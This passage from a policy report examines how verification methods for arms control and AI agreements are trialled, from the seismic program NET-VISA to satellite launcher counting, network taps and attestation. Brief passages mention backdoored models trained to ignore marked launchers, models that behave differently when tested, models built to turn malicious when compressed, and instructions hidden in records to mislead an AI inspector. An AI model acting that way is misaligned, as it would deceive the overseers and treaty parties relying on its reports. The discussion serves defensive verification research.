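Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a severe trade-off. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that refuses a trial may likewise be protecting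 something other than a violation.

The missile talks of the 1980s went better. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed monitoring a single production plant with a sensor that would not reveal the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also reconsidered, concluding that their military had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

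This Soviet change of mind is a problem for the theory because it had more to do with new leaders' trust in their own generals than with any change in what inspectors could see. Politics may therefore determine how severe the trade-off seems. The case fits well with Panda and McKeon's view that the main obstacles are political. Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off makes domestic politics difficult, since each side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The INF case suggests that politics and the trade-off affect each other.

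States have also accepted a lot of exposure. Baker points out that nearly all of them disclosed where their civilian nuclear facilities were, and that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Coe and Vaynman could answer that these disclosures did little military harm. Their theory would be easier to test if researchers could measure that harm before knowing whether an agreement had followed.

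The trade-off may be worse for technologies with both civilian and military uses, a question Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine in *Dual Use Deception*. As *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises their argument, inspectors need to see more when the two uses are harder to tell apart, and inspection is likely to reveal more secrets when the uses are more closely connected. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that general arms control for AI is therefore unlikely to succeed, but argues that controls on developing superintelligence could work even if the trade-off is not ideal. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state that expects a race to superintelligence to leave it worse off is less tempted to cheat, so weaker monitoring could deter it.

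### When a trial exposes secrets early

In Coe and Vaynman's model, both sides already know how much harm monitoring would do to the host. Real governments often have to guess, and a trial can give them evidence, as the 1967 exercise did without letting a rival in. Baker expects a similar benefit from limited early monitoring of AI, which would let the parties find out whether they can tolerate the drawbacks while the stakes are low. If the trial shows that the fears were exaggerated, or helps engineers redesign the instrument to reveal less, the host will have less to fear from the eventual treaty.

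The host of a trial at a real site cannot take back what rival inspectors learn there. If a treaty follows and would have revealed the same things, the host has only revealed them early, but if no treaty follows, it has revealed them and gained nothing in return. A government that expects one trial in three to lead to a treaty should therefore weigh the harm from about three trials' exposure against each treaty it hopes to get.

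Trials for AI agreements could have this problem before any inspection starts. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that rivals who develop verification technology together may have to disclose the technology they already have. Inspectors who enter a data centre only to confirm how much computing power it has might also see its security systems. Hardware that works independently of the chips under inspection might avoid some of this disclosure.

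Daley argues that attempts to limit what inspectors see leave more uncertainty about compliance. Domestic opponents can use that uncertainty to demand stricter monitoring, which exposes more. A trial that protects secrets well could start this cycle if its results are too vague to reassure anyone.

The host can avoid most of the exposure by using a mock site, as Norway did with its imitation bomb plant. Such a trial can test instruments and procedures and find leaks. But a host that plans to cheat gives up nothing by behaving well at a mock site, so its rival learns almost nothing about whether to trust the host.

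## What would it take to trial an AI system as a treaty monitor?

Several organisations that monitor nuclear activities already use machine learning, mostly to sort data for human analysts. A future treaty could give AI a larger role, such as counting missile launchers in satellite images. Rival governments would then have to rely on a program whose mistakes neither can fully predict. The test-ban monitoring network is the best guide to how they might come to do so, because its members include the United States, Russia and China, and its staff have spent years testing such a program.

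### A learning program in the test-ban network

The network's data centre in Vienna has to work out which signals from its stations came from the same earthquake or explosion. From 2001 it used a program that searched for events on a worldwide grid. Analysts then removed false events from the program's list and added missed ones.

A newer program, NET-VISA, uses a statistical model of how events produce signals, including how often each station misses a real signal or records a false one. For each possible event, the program compares how likely the recorded signals would be if the event had happened and if it had not. It then searches for the set of events that best explains all the data. It learns many of its settings from events that analysts have already confirmed.

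Between July 2018 and July 2019 the old program found 70 per cent of the events in the final reviewed bulletin, and NET-VISA found 86 per cent. NET-VISA therefore missed fewer than half as many, roughly in line with the 60 per cent reduction that *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reported. But 53 per cent of the events NET-VISA proposed, and 56 per cent of those the old program proposed, did not appear in the final bulletin. Some were real but too weak to meet the bulletin's rules, and others were spurious, so neither program could have replaced the analysts.

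The bulletin was also an imperfect benchmark, because analysts had built it largely by correcting the old program's list. In an earlier test, two analysts checked 116 extra events that NET-VISA had proposed from three days of data their colleagues had already reviewed, and found that 42 were real.

Some reviewers worried that a program that learns where earthquakes usually happen might overlook a nuclear test in a place with little seismic activity. Its designers had allowed for this by giving every place on Earth some probability of an event. For North Korea's third nuclear test, in 2013, the unusual location lowered the score by only 12.7 points, to 821.5. A much weaker explosion would have a smaller margin. The problem is worse for another approach, which matches new signals against a library of old ones. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* notes that this approach cannot detect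 events where none have happened before.

NET-VISA began with a workshop in 2009. The centre's staff tested it on a full year of old data, ran it alongside the old program from July 2017, and let all analysts consult its extra events from January 2018. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a working group of member states approved it in 2025 as the new starting point for the analysts' review. This took 16 years from the workshop, even though the program only makes suggestions to people. There was little urgency, since the old program had detected every North Korean test.

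Governments agreed that an event in the final bulletin must meet a formal definition, which requires signals from at least three primary stations. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), of Australia's geological agency, found that NET-VISA formed some events that did not meet this definition, and that applying it reduced the program's performance by 5 per cent. The definition dates from the GSETT-3 trial of the 1990s and was partly meant to limit the analysts' workload, so Nikolova and Spiliopoulos suggest revising it. Rival states could find it much harder to renegotiate a treaty's definition than to improve a program.

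### Reviewing surveillance footage

Nuclear inspectors also use cameras to check that nobody moves material without declaring it. The cameras produce far more images than people can comfortably review, and in January 2025 the IAEA held a workshop on how AI could help. The European Union's nuclear inspectorate is introducing a tool that cuts the number of events needing manual review by 98 per cent, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026).

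The centre, which developed the tool, says the tool still finds everything that matters. But the 98 per cent figure measures only the work saved. To estimate how many relevant events the tool discards, inspectors would have to review a sample of the discarded footage, including footage of someone deliberately moving a container.

Nuclear plants differ so much that one model may not work everywhere. IAEA specialists helped develop a tool that trains a separate small classifier for each camera and area of interest. If a treaty used this approach, the parties would have to test each classifier, since good results in one storage hall would be weak evidence of how well the tool works in another. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) explores a different approach for IAEA images, using large general-purpose models that handle more than one kind of data. A single model could be easier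 to certify across many sites, but a flaw in it would affect all of them.

### Counting launchers from space

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia had already stopped allowing inspections. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes keeping the treaty's limits and checking them by satellite. Under this method, called *cooperative technical means*, each country would help the other's satellites see its weapons, for example by opening a missile silo during a satellite pass or painting codes on its bombers.

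AI would do some of the routine monitoring. Radar satellites can watch an air base at night and through cloud, and an algorithm would detect, classify and count the bombers. When the weather cleared, it would direct a sharper optical camera to read the bombers' codes. Software could also look for signs of traffic around warhead stores, where the host might cover the roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them so that passing trucks leave a visible trace.

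Morić and Korda illustrate the method with radar images of the Dyagilevo air base in Russia, on which an algorithm has marked aeroplanes and helicopters. This makes the idea plausible, but governments would need error rates from many bases and seasons. Some tasks may be impossible with commercial images, however good the software is. The fins that distinguish a nuclear-capable B-52 are about 30 centimetres long, the size of a single pixel in the sharpest widely sold images. Even human analysts could not tell whether one picture of a submarine with its hatches open showed missile canisters or protective seals.

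The United States already uses similar tools for its own intelligence. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long of MIT writes that machine learning helps with much of the initial processing of American satellite images. An intelligence agency can choose its own software and keep its mistakes secret, but a treaty monitor's results would have to convince the country accused of a violation.

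### Why an AI monitor is harder to trust than a cable

Specialists could list most of the faults of the 1988 CORRTEX cable in advance. They knew that a crooked hole or an unfamiliar rock would distort the reading, and they could calculate roughly by how much. Reading the millions of learned numbers in an image classifier doesn't reveal which launchers it will miss.

Even NET-VISA, which is built around a physical model and much easier to interpret than most AI systems, has surprised its developers. In one test period it proposed 16 per cent more events than the old program worldwide, but more than twice as many around the eastern Mediterranean. The developers suspected that it was making more use of a station on Crete, but couldn't be sure without further study.

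A learned monitor may also fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a model trained on summer pictures may miss launchers in snow. The same problem affects seismic detectors, which developers have mostly tested with fairly complete networks. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to the effects of missing data and added noise. A host could deliberately cause either problem by switching off a station or running heavy machinery beside it.

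Hosts can also exploit weaknesses in an AI system that people don't share. Image changes that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. A host cannot edit the other side's satellite pictures, but it can change what they show by painting its vehicles or arranging netting over them.

The builder could also cheat by training a model to work normally but ignore any launcher with a certain pattern on its roof. Inspectors might find a hidden transmitter by taking an instrument apart, but this behaviour would have no separate part to find. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts can independently check the physical measurements made by traditional arms control instruments, but have no agreed way to establish from a model's internal workings that it is safe. Some AI models may also behave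 differently when they can tell that they are being tested.

Finally, each update to an AI model creates a new instrument. Retraining can change the model's answers on many images even if its average accuracy improves, whereas a replacement cable of the same design should behave much like the old one.

AI monitors have two advantages in a trial. They are easy to test, because a model can process thousands of images in a day, whereas each test of CORRTEX required a nuclear explosion. Software can also be copied exactly. If both countries run the same model on the same images, they should get the same answers, and neither has to trust a machine that the other operates. This makes authentication easier than it was for warhead detectors, though it doesn't protect against a flaw hidden in the shared model.

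### An AI inspector that reads secrets

A more ambitious proposal is to let an AI system read secret documents and report only a verdict. The system would work like the information barriers built for warheads, but could handle evidence that can't be reduced to a few measurements. For example, it might read a factory's production records and report whether they were consistent with the declared number of missiles. The host would keep the computer on its own site, disconnected from any network, and erase its memory afterwards.

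An inspector learns little from a single yes-or-no answer, but 20 questions of the inspector's choosing can distinguish among 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. That could be enough to determine a secret number, such as a missile's range. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how many the inspector could ask.

The verdict would also be hard to challenge. If the system reported a violation, the host would want to know why, but an explanation might reveal the secret. If it reported compliance, the inspector would have to consider whether the host had forged the records or hidden instructions in them that misled the model. A trial could test some of this with invented records, half of them with planted violations, but the results would be a poor guide to how the system would handle real archives, which are messier and which the host has much more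 reason to falsify.

An image monitor is a better candidate for a first trial because people can check its answers. If the model marks a vehicle as a launcher, analysts from both countries can look at the same picture.

### Setting up a joint trial

If two rivals have limited their mobile missile launchers and want to know whether a model can count them, they first have to agree exactly what it should count. Satellites cannot see into garages, so it is better to ask how many launchers of the declared types are standing in the open during an agreed satellite pass, after the host has rolled them out, than how many are at the base. The parties also need rules for half-covered vehicles, training dummies, and launchers without missiles. Open Skies members did similar work when they defined the resolution of a camera. As NET-VISA showed, the parties should also settle whether the model has to follow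 the definition strictly even when it would perform better otherwise.

The parties then need images that both sides can use. Sharing images from spy satellites would reveal too much about the satellites' capabilities, but Morić and Korda note that governments can share commercial images openly. Each side might still suspect a company based in the other country of altering its images, so the parties could buy images of the same bases from suppliers in both countries and check that they are consistent.

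Next, both countries contribute training pictures of their own launchers and of similar-looking vehicles, such as cranes and fuel trucks. The pictures should cover different seasons, lighting and camouflage. The closest precedent is the set of reference readings of Soviet missiles that both sides confirmed under the INF Treaty. Those readings took only a few measurements, while an image model may need thousands of pictures. Rivals have little experience of building a collection like that together. Each side should check the other's labels, because a host could mislabel some of its launchers to teach the model to overlook them. Both should also be able to repeat the training and confirm that it produces the same model, or at least one that gives almost identical answers.

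Before the test, the parties have to freeze the model, the software that prepares the images, and the score above which the model reports a launcher, since changing any of these can change the count. Each country keeps a copy and compares its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, with the other's. If anyone changes even one number in the model, the codes will no longer match.

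The test-ban network has recently moved toward keeping its software's settings fixed for longer. NET-VISA used to relearn many of its settings every week from the previous 60 days of data. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes settings learned from five to ten years of data, which the centre could leave unchanged for a year or more to make the results more consistent. Member states approved a version with long-term settings. However, a program with fixed settings adapts more slowly when a station changes.

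### Planting violations

The parties should test the model on pictures that its developers have never seen. Each country could stage scenes at its own bases, some with the declared number of launchers and some with an extra one. It might park the extra launcher among trucks, cover it with netting or repaint it. Each country would record the correct answers and give the other a digital fingerprint of the record, so that neither could change its answers later. The two countries would reveal which pictures belonged to the test only after no more changes could be made to the model.

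Parts of such a trial have been done before. Organisers planted deceptions in the 1967 American warhead exercise, and the CTBTO regularly tests the proficiency of the laboratories that analyse its radioactive samples. But rivals have rarely, if ever, staged violations for each other. To do so, they would need written assurances that a planted launcher was not a real breach.

Sharing the model also lets a country test thousands of paint schemes in private until it finds one that the model misses. A secret model would be harder to evade, but the accused country would have no reason to believe its results. The parties could use both, with each keeping private tools to decide where to look more closely and the shared model producing the official counts. The shared model would then not have to catch everything, but the trial should still measure how well it performs against a team that has a copy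 and several months to attack it.

### Scoring the results

Comparing total counts would hide some errors. If the model misses one launcher and labels a crane as a launcher, its total will still be correct. The scorers therefore need to match the vehicles the model reports with those on the ground, and to agree how close two positions must be to count as a match. Seismologists faced the same problem when comparing NET-VISA's events with the analysts'. In one comparison, they treated two events as the same if they shared at least two signals and lay within 20 degrees and 120 seconds of each other.

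Suppose the trial used 400 pictures and produced these results:

| Scene | Pictures | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra launcher in plain view | 60 | 0 missed |
| Extra launcher under netting | 20 | 2 missed |
| Extra launcher with altered paintwork | 20 | 9 missed |
| No extra launcher, ordinary traffic | 250 | 2 false alarms |
| No extra launcher, but an inflatable decoy | 50 | 15 false alarms |

The model detected 89 of the 100 planted launchers, but it missed nearly half of those with altered paint. A party that wanted to cheat would therefore repaint its launchers. The parties could retrain the model on more paint schemes, require standard markings, or supplement the satellites with another method. The false alarms caused by decoys would matter less if the treaty also banned decoys. Because the results vary so much between kinds of scene, the parties should set a separate passing score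 for each.

A trial should also test the analysts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* recommends measuring how people and AI perform together in realistic conditions, as well as testing for false alarms and deliberate manipulation. Some analysts could count launchers with the model and others without it. If those using the model stopped looking carefully wherever it flagged nothing, they might miss launchers they would have found without it.

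### Handling disputes and updates

An alarm from the model would only prompt a second look. Analysts from both countries would examine the flagged vehicle, and if they disagreed, the host could move it into the open for another satellite pass. Disputes that remained would go to a joint commission, which Morić and Korda also recommend. The INF Treaty had a similar rule for opening canisters with suspicious neutron readings. During the trial, the parties should stage at least one false alarm to find out whether the host can clear itself without revealing anything else.

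The commission will be able to settle disputes more easily if people can check the system's reasons. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) tries to provide such reasons for seismic events. If a nearby station recorded nothing when physics suggests it should have, a human analyst treats this as a sign that the event was false, and the proposed system uses the same evidence. For launchers, the equivalent evidence might be the vehicle's length and number of axles.

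The parties will eventually want to change the model when a new launcher or satellite comes into use. The test-ban network offers a precedent for physical instruments, because the CTBTO reviews a station's certification again when a renovation or equipment change significantly affects it. In 2025 it worked on 62 replacement projects that required such a review. For an AI monitor, both sides would rerun the old test to check whether the model had become worse at anything, then test it on a new sealed set, since developers would already have seen the first one. They should also retest an unchanged model from time to time, because camouflage and vehicles change.

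Although AI improves quickly, an older model may still be good enough to monitor a treaty if it catches the realistic ways a host could hide a launcher. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers the pace of AI progress an overstated objection to agreements on military AI, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. But a host could use image-generating and design tools to find new camouflage faster than the parties could certify a response, so the parties would need an emergency procedure for suspending the model and relying on human analysts.

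In ordinary cases, they could keep using the old version until the new one had passed. The data centre in Vienna did this with its seismic software, running the new program, NET-VISA, beside the old one for eight years before member states approved the change.

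## How are methods for checking agreements about AI being tested?

To check a treaty that limits AI, inspectors have to find out what the computers in a rival's data centres are doing without seeing the models, data and code that the rival wants to protect. Engineers have designed several ways to do this, and a few small teams are building the first pilot systems. They have published results for some components but not yet for a complete system.

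### What an inspector would have to check

Developers use AI chips mainly for *training*, which creates or changes a model, and *inference*, which runs a finished model to answer requests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the Sheffield engineering company Amodo, gives three examples of claims that a country might have to prove: that a set of chips is used only for inference, that the model on those chips has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data.

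All three claims concern chips, which are easier to track than anything else a developer needs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, but large-scale AI development requires data centres full of hardware that inspectors can find and measure.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to check both that the host describes its declared work truthfully and that it does no undeclared work, whether on known chips or in a hidden data centre. Suppose a known data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of that time, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours equal a month's work by 500 chips. That may be too little for a forbidden training run. But 20 such data centres would together leave a month's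 work by 10,000 chips unexplained, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect it to become easier to train one model across many sites.

Even a perfect check would show only that a country had followed the rule. A model trained within an agreed size limit might still be dangerous, and Baker and colleagues leave open which technical rules would reduce the risks.

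### Counting chips and limiting their connections

The simplest method is for inspectors to visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start this immediately if they were willing to give access. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests hardware lists modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA, but rates their feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand them.

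A chip could also help to prove where it is. A server sends it a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the method works only if nobody can extract the key and use it in another device.

An inventory shows who has the chips but not what they do with them. Limiting the connections between chips is one way to restrict their use without looking inside them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Inference would still work because text is a small amount of data. Large training runs would not, because the groups would constantly have to exchange corrections to the model over the slow links.

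Training a model across several groups requires sending far more data between them than producing text does. Suppose each group can send one megabyte a second. A group producing 100,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, needs less than half of that. A single exchange of corrections for a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, comes to 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days. Training normally needs many thousands of exchanges. A cheater could compress the corrections or exchange them less often, so the parties would have to revise the limit as training methods improved. One group could still train a small model by itself.

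### Recording traffic and checking samples

More specific claims require evidence about individual pieces of work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes collecting it with *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The system would work like this:

1. The inspector's tap copies all traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. It calculates *hashes*, digital fingerprints that do not reveal the content.
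2. Both sides receive the hashes. The host stores the traffic and keeps a list of what it contains.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching traffic to a sealed room inside the data centre.
4. In that room, computers belonging to each side check the traffic against the hashes and repeat the declared work. This is *recomputation*.
5. If the two sides' computers agree, only a short verdict leaves the room.

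The host has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will pick. Suppose it cheats in one piece of work out of every 1,000, and the inspector checks 300 a day. The inspector has a 26 per cent chance of catching the host on a given day, but a chance of more than 99.9 per cent over 30 days, however large the data centre is. This assumes that the cheating shows up in the recorded traffic and that the check can detect it.

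In the warhead trials, the two sides tried to build instruments that both could trust. Cankaya considers this hopeless for complex chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in their Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering the impurities in the silicon, without adding any circuitry.

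Under Cankaya's design, each side therefore trusts only its own computers and monitors what the other side's computers send. A glass splitter, simple enough to examine under a microscope, gives the host a copy of everything the inspector's tap sends out. The host recalculates the hashes to make sure they contain nothing extra. The host's equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in the timing or colour of the light. A second splitter lets the inspector check that the host changed nothing else.

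Engineers still have to decide where the taps should go. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting them on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world. Taps on the links between chips would record more of the work, but those links carry far more data, and even a slight delay would slow the chips down. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares options for what to fingerprint, from whole data packets to only their contents.

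A failed check is also hard to interpret, because the host may have cheated or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit. Cankaya wants engineers to find the common causes of false alarms before anyone relies on the system, and the two sides to agree in advance how they will investigate failures. The two sides would also need to limit how many failures can go unexplained, because an inspector's computer could be designed to fail in ways that leak information one bit at a time.

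### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation is harder because AI chips don't always give the same output for the same input. They round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can vary. If a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,010. Such a difference occasionally changes a word in a model's answer, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

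The method in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for these harmless differences. The inspector runs a trusted copy of the model with the same settings and measures how far the host's tokens depart from that copy's predictions. The researchers tried to detect models whose numbers had been rounded to four bits to make them cheaper to run. Given 300 tokens, the method ranked an altered run as more suspicious than an unaltered one over 99.9 per cent of the time.

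This is a strong result, but the number of false alarms depends on where the inspector sets the threshold. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even one false alarm in 10,000 would mean hundreds of false alarms daily.

The method also depends on having the right copy for comparison. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* describes an attempt to use it to detect models that an attacker has designed to turn malicious when compressed to four bits, with the uncompressed model as the comparison copy. The method also wrongly flagged honest four-bit models, for all three models and both types of compression tested. It can detect that a model has changed but not whether the change is malicious. An agreement that permits compression would therefore have to require the host to declare the exact version it runs, so that inspectors could recompute with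 the same version.

A more recent approach aims for an exact match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software imitating a chip can reproduce the chip's rounding. If this works at scale, inspectors will no longer have to tolerate small differences, which could hide cheating.

### Power, memory and signed reports

Checking samples of declared work cannot reveal a job that is missing from the records. Power meters can help, because a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one. If the host reports little activity but its racks are drawing nearly full power, it may be running undeclared work. The readings are too coarse to reveal a model's design, but they may also be too coarse to distinguish a forbidden job from a permitted one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be enough if a well-resourced state were trying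 to cheat. They think temporary access to the host's code would help, since inspectors could then record the power readings that each kind of work produces.

A hidden job also needs memory. Inspectors could have a machine's memory filled with random data and require proof that all of it was there, which would leave no room for anything else. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports on Amodo's first experiments, with Nvidia's H200 chips. Wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write to. Without the disks, the estimate falls to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe of that length would take up about 3 per cent of the machine's working time, but the host could hide data on the disks.

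*Attestation* gets the evidence from the hardware. The machine takes a fingerprint of the software and the model it has loaded, then signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved model. Some AI chips can already do this through a feature called *confidential computing*.

However, an inspector then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be in the host's own country. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, the feature also offers limited protection against physical tampering and does not yet suit the largest models. Alternatively, the host could use a *zero-knowledge proof* to prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer, without revealing the model. Producing these proofs has taken vastly more computing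 than the work they cover, but researchers at the workshop described rapid progress and thought that proofs for leading models could keep pace with inference in the coming years.

### What is ready now

Three broad assessments agree that most technical methods need more work, but they differ on how much:

| Assessment | Could start now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections of data centres | The vast majority of methods, which need years of research; a secure processor added to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test |
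| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | Features built into chips, network taps and sensors, all of which a state could probably evade at present |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources or share knowledge about risks | Rules on computing in data centres, which five years of serious effort could make verifiable |

Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about equipment. They think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. The disagreement with less optimistic views is smaller than it seems, because a team may build a working tap in months, but it will take longer to find out whether a hostile government can defeat it. Harack and colleagues also say that the difficulty and cost of installing such equipment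 on a large scale are unclear.

The three assessments are also not fully independent. Miles Brundage helped write both the Oxford report and Baker's, and Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford report and led the third assessment. In such a small field, a shared mistake could easily go unnoticed.

### The first pilots

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR to check inference on a rack of H200 chips, but it has not yet published results for the whole system. In August 2026, Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, suggested in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's AI Security Institute review the pilot and try to disguise training as inference. That would be a good test of the claim that a set of chips only runs finished models. Milton, who openly has an interest in the field growing, estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on AI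 verification and that total spending so far is below £15 million.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is setting up a more adversarial test at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version with 16 Nvidia H100 chips in two servers. The servers will run real work while the equipment checks claims about where the chips are, how the host uses them and which model they have loaded. One device will sign power readings, another will watch and restrict network traffic, and the chips will attest to which model is loaded. A separate computer will compare all this with the host's signed list of jobs.

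The institute will run the attacks and write the test plan without showing it to Lucid. It may swap components, fake power readings or signed reports, and look for hidden network routes. Both sides will agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the results will be published even if the system fails. The project has 18 months and no results yet.

Lucid Computing has also set targets for the system, which must work out the amount of computing from power readings to within 10 per cent, and detect chips moved without permission and traffic above the approved limit. An error of 10 per cent on 16 chips is less than two chips' worth of work, but on 100,000 chips it would be 10,000 chips' worth. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has solved how to scale up to that size, and says the system is not good enough for a treaty.

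Both pilots go beyond the mathematical work that the field has mostly done so far. Lucid cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the algorithms for recomputation had advanced a lot, but that work on securing the recomputation computers, installing taps and physical security was behind schedule. Nobody had yet attacked a recomputation system to find its weaknesses.

### Who has taken part

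The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley with about 40 people. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed on a basic system to build first. The host would declare its work, and the inspector would check it with added devices and a separate secure set of computers. The participants planned demonstrations but did not test any equipment together.

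Governments have also tested AI models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes brought together bodies from nine countries and the European Union in November 2024. For its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make things up. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. This work would be useful for an agreement that required models to pass safety tests, because two honest countries could otherwise get different scores for the same model. But anyone could download Llama, so the institutes did not have to protect a secret model or check whether a host had swapped in a different one.

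No published test of methods for checking AI agreements has included both American and Chinese participants. China was not a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, and the pilots by Amodo and Lucid are British and European projects. Participants at the Berkeley workshop discussed when and how to bring in Chinese researchers. Cankaya writes that they found essentially no community in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties, though this was an outsider's assessment.

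A red team can imitate a rival's attacks, but it can't reproduce a rival's distrust. Lucid's hosts agreed to have the equipment in a working cluster, and a friendly institute has little reason to fear that a tap will send its models to a foreign intelligence service. An American or Chinese company would have to decide whether to accept a rival's tap at all. Even allied British and American teams argued over who could check the equipment when they rehearsed dismantling a warhead.

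### When cryptography fails after a trial

Most methods for checking AI agreements depend on cryptography. After a trial, a mathematician or an AI model might find a weakness in one of the algorithms, which could make a system unsafe even if it had withstood every attack in the trial and nobody had touched the equipment since. If someone broke the signatures used for attestation, a host could forge a chip's report about which model it was running. If a host could find two different pieces of traffic with the same hash, it could send the forbidden one and later show inspectors the harmless one. Amodo lists resistance to this second attack as a possible requirement for its hashing device.

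Old records would be a particular problem for network taps, because Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to challenge those records long after the work was done. Switching to a stronger hash would protect only new traffic. To protect stored traffic, the two sides would have to check it against its old hashes and calculate new ones before anyone could exploit the weakness. They would then need to repeat the parts of the trial that relied on the old algorithm.

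## How could a staged trial bring AI-based verification into use sooner?

The American and Chinese governments resumed talks about AI risks only in 2026, and they are not negotiating limits on AI. Their specialists could still start testing ways to check such limits, beginning with work that reveals no secrets. How much time this would save depends on what else would hold up a treaty.

### Where the talks stand

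The US and Chinese governments held a round of talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They then stopped formal discussion of AI risks for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese views. They agreed on a new dialogue when President Trump visited China in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thought it could start within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place about four months later, in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

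During President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

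Verification does not seem to have been on the agenda. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any verification mechanism. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of misunderstanding between rivals.

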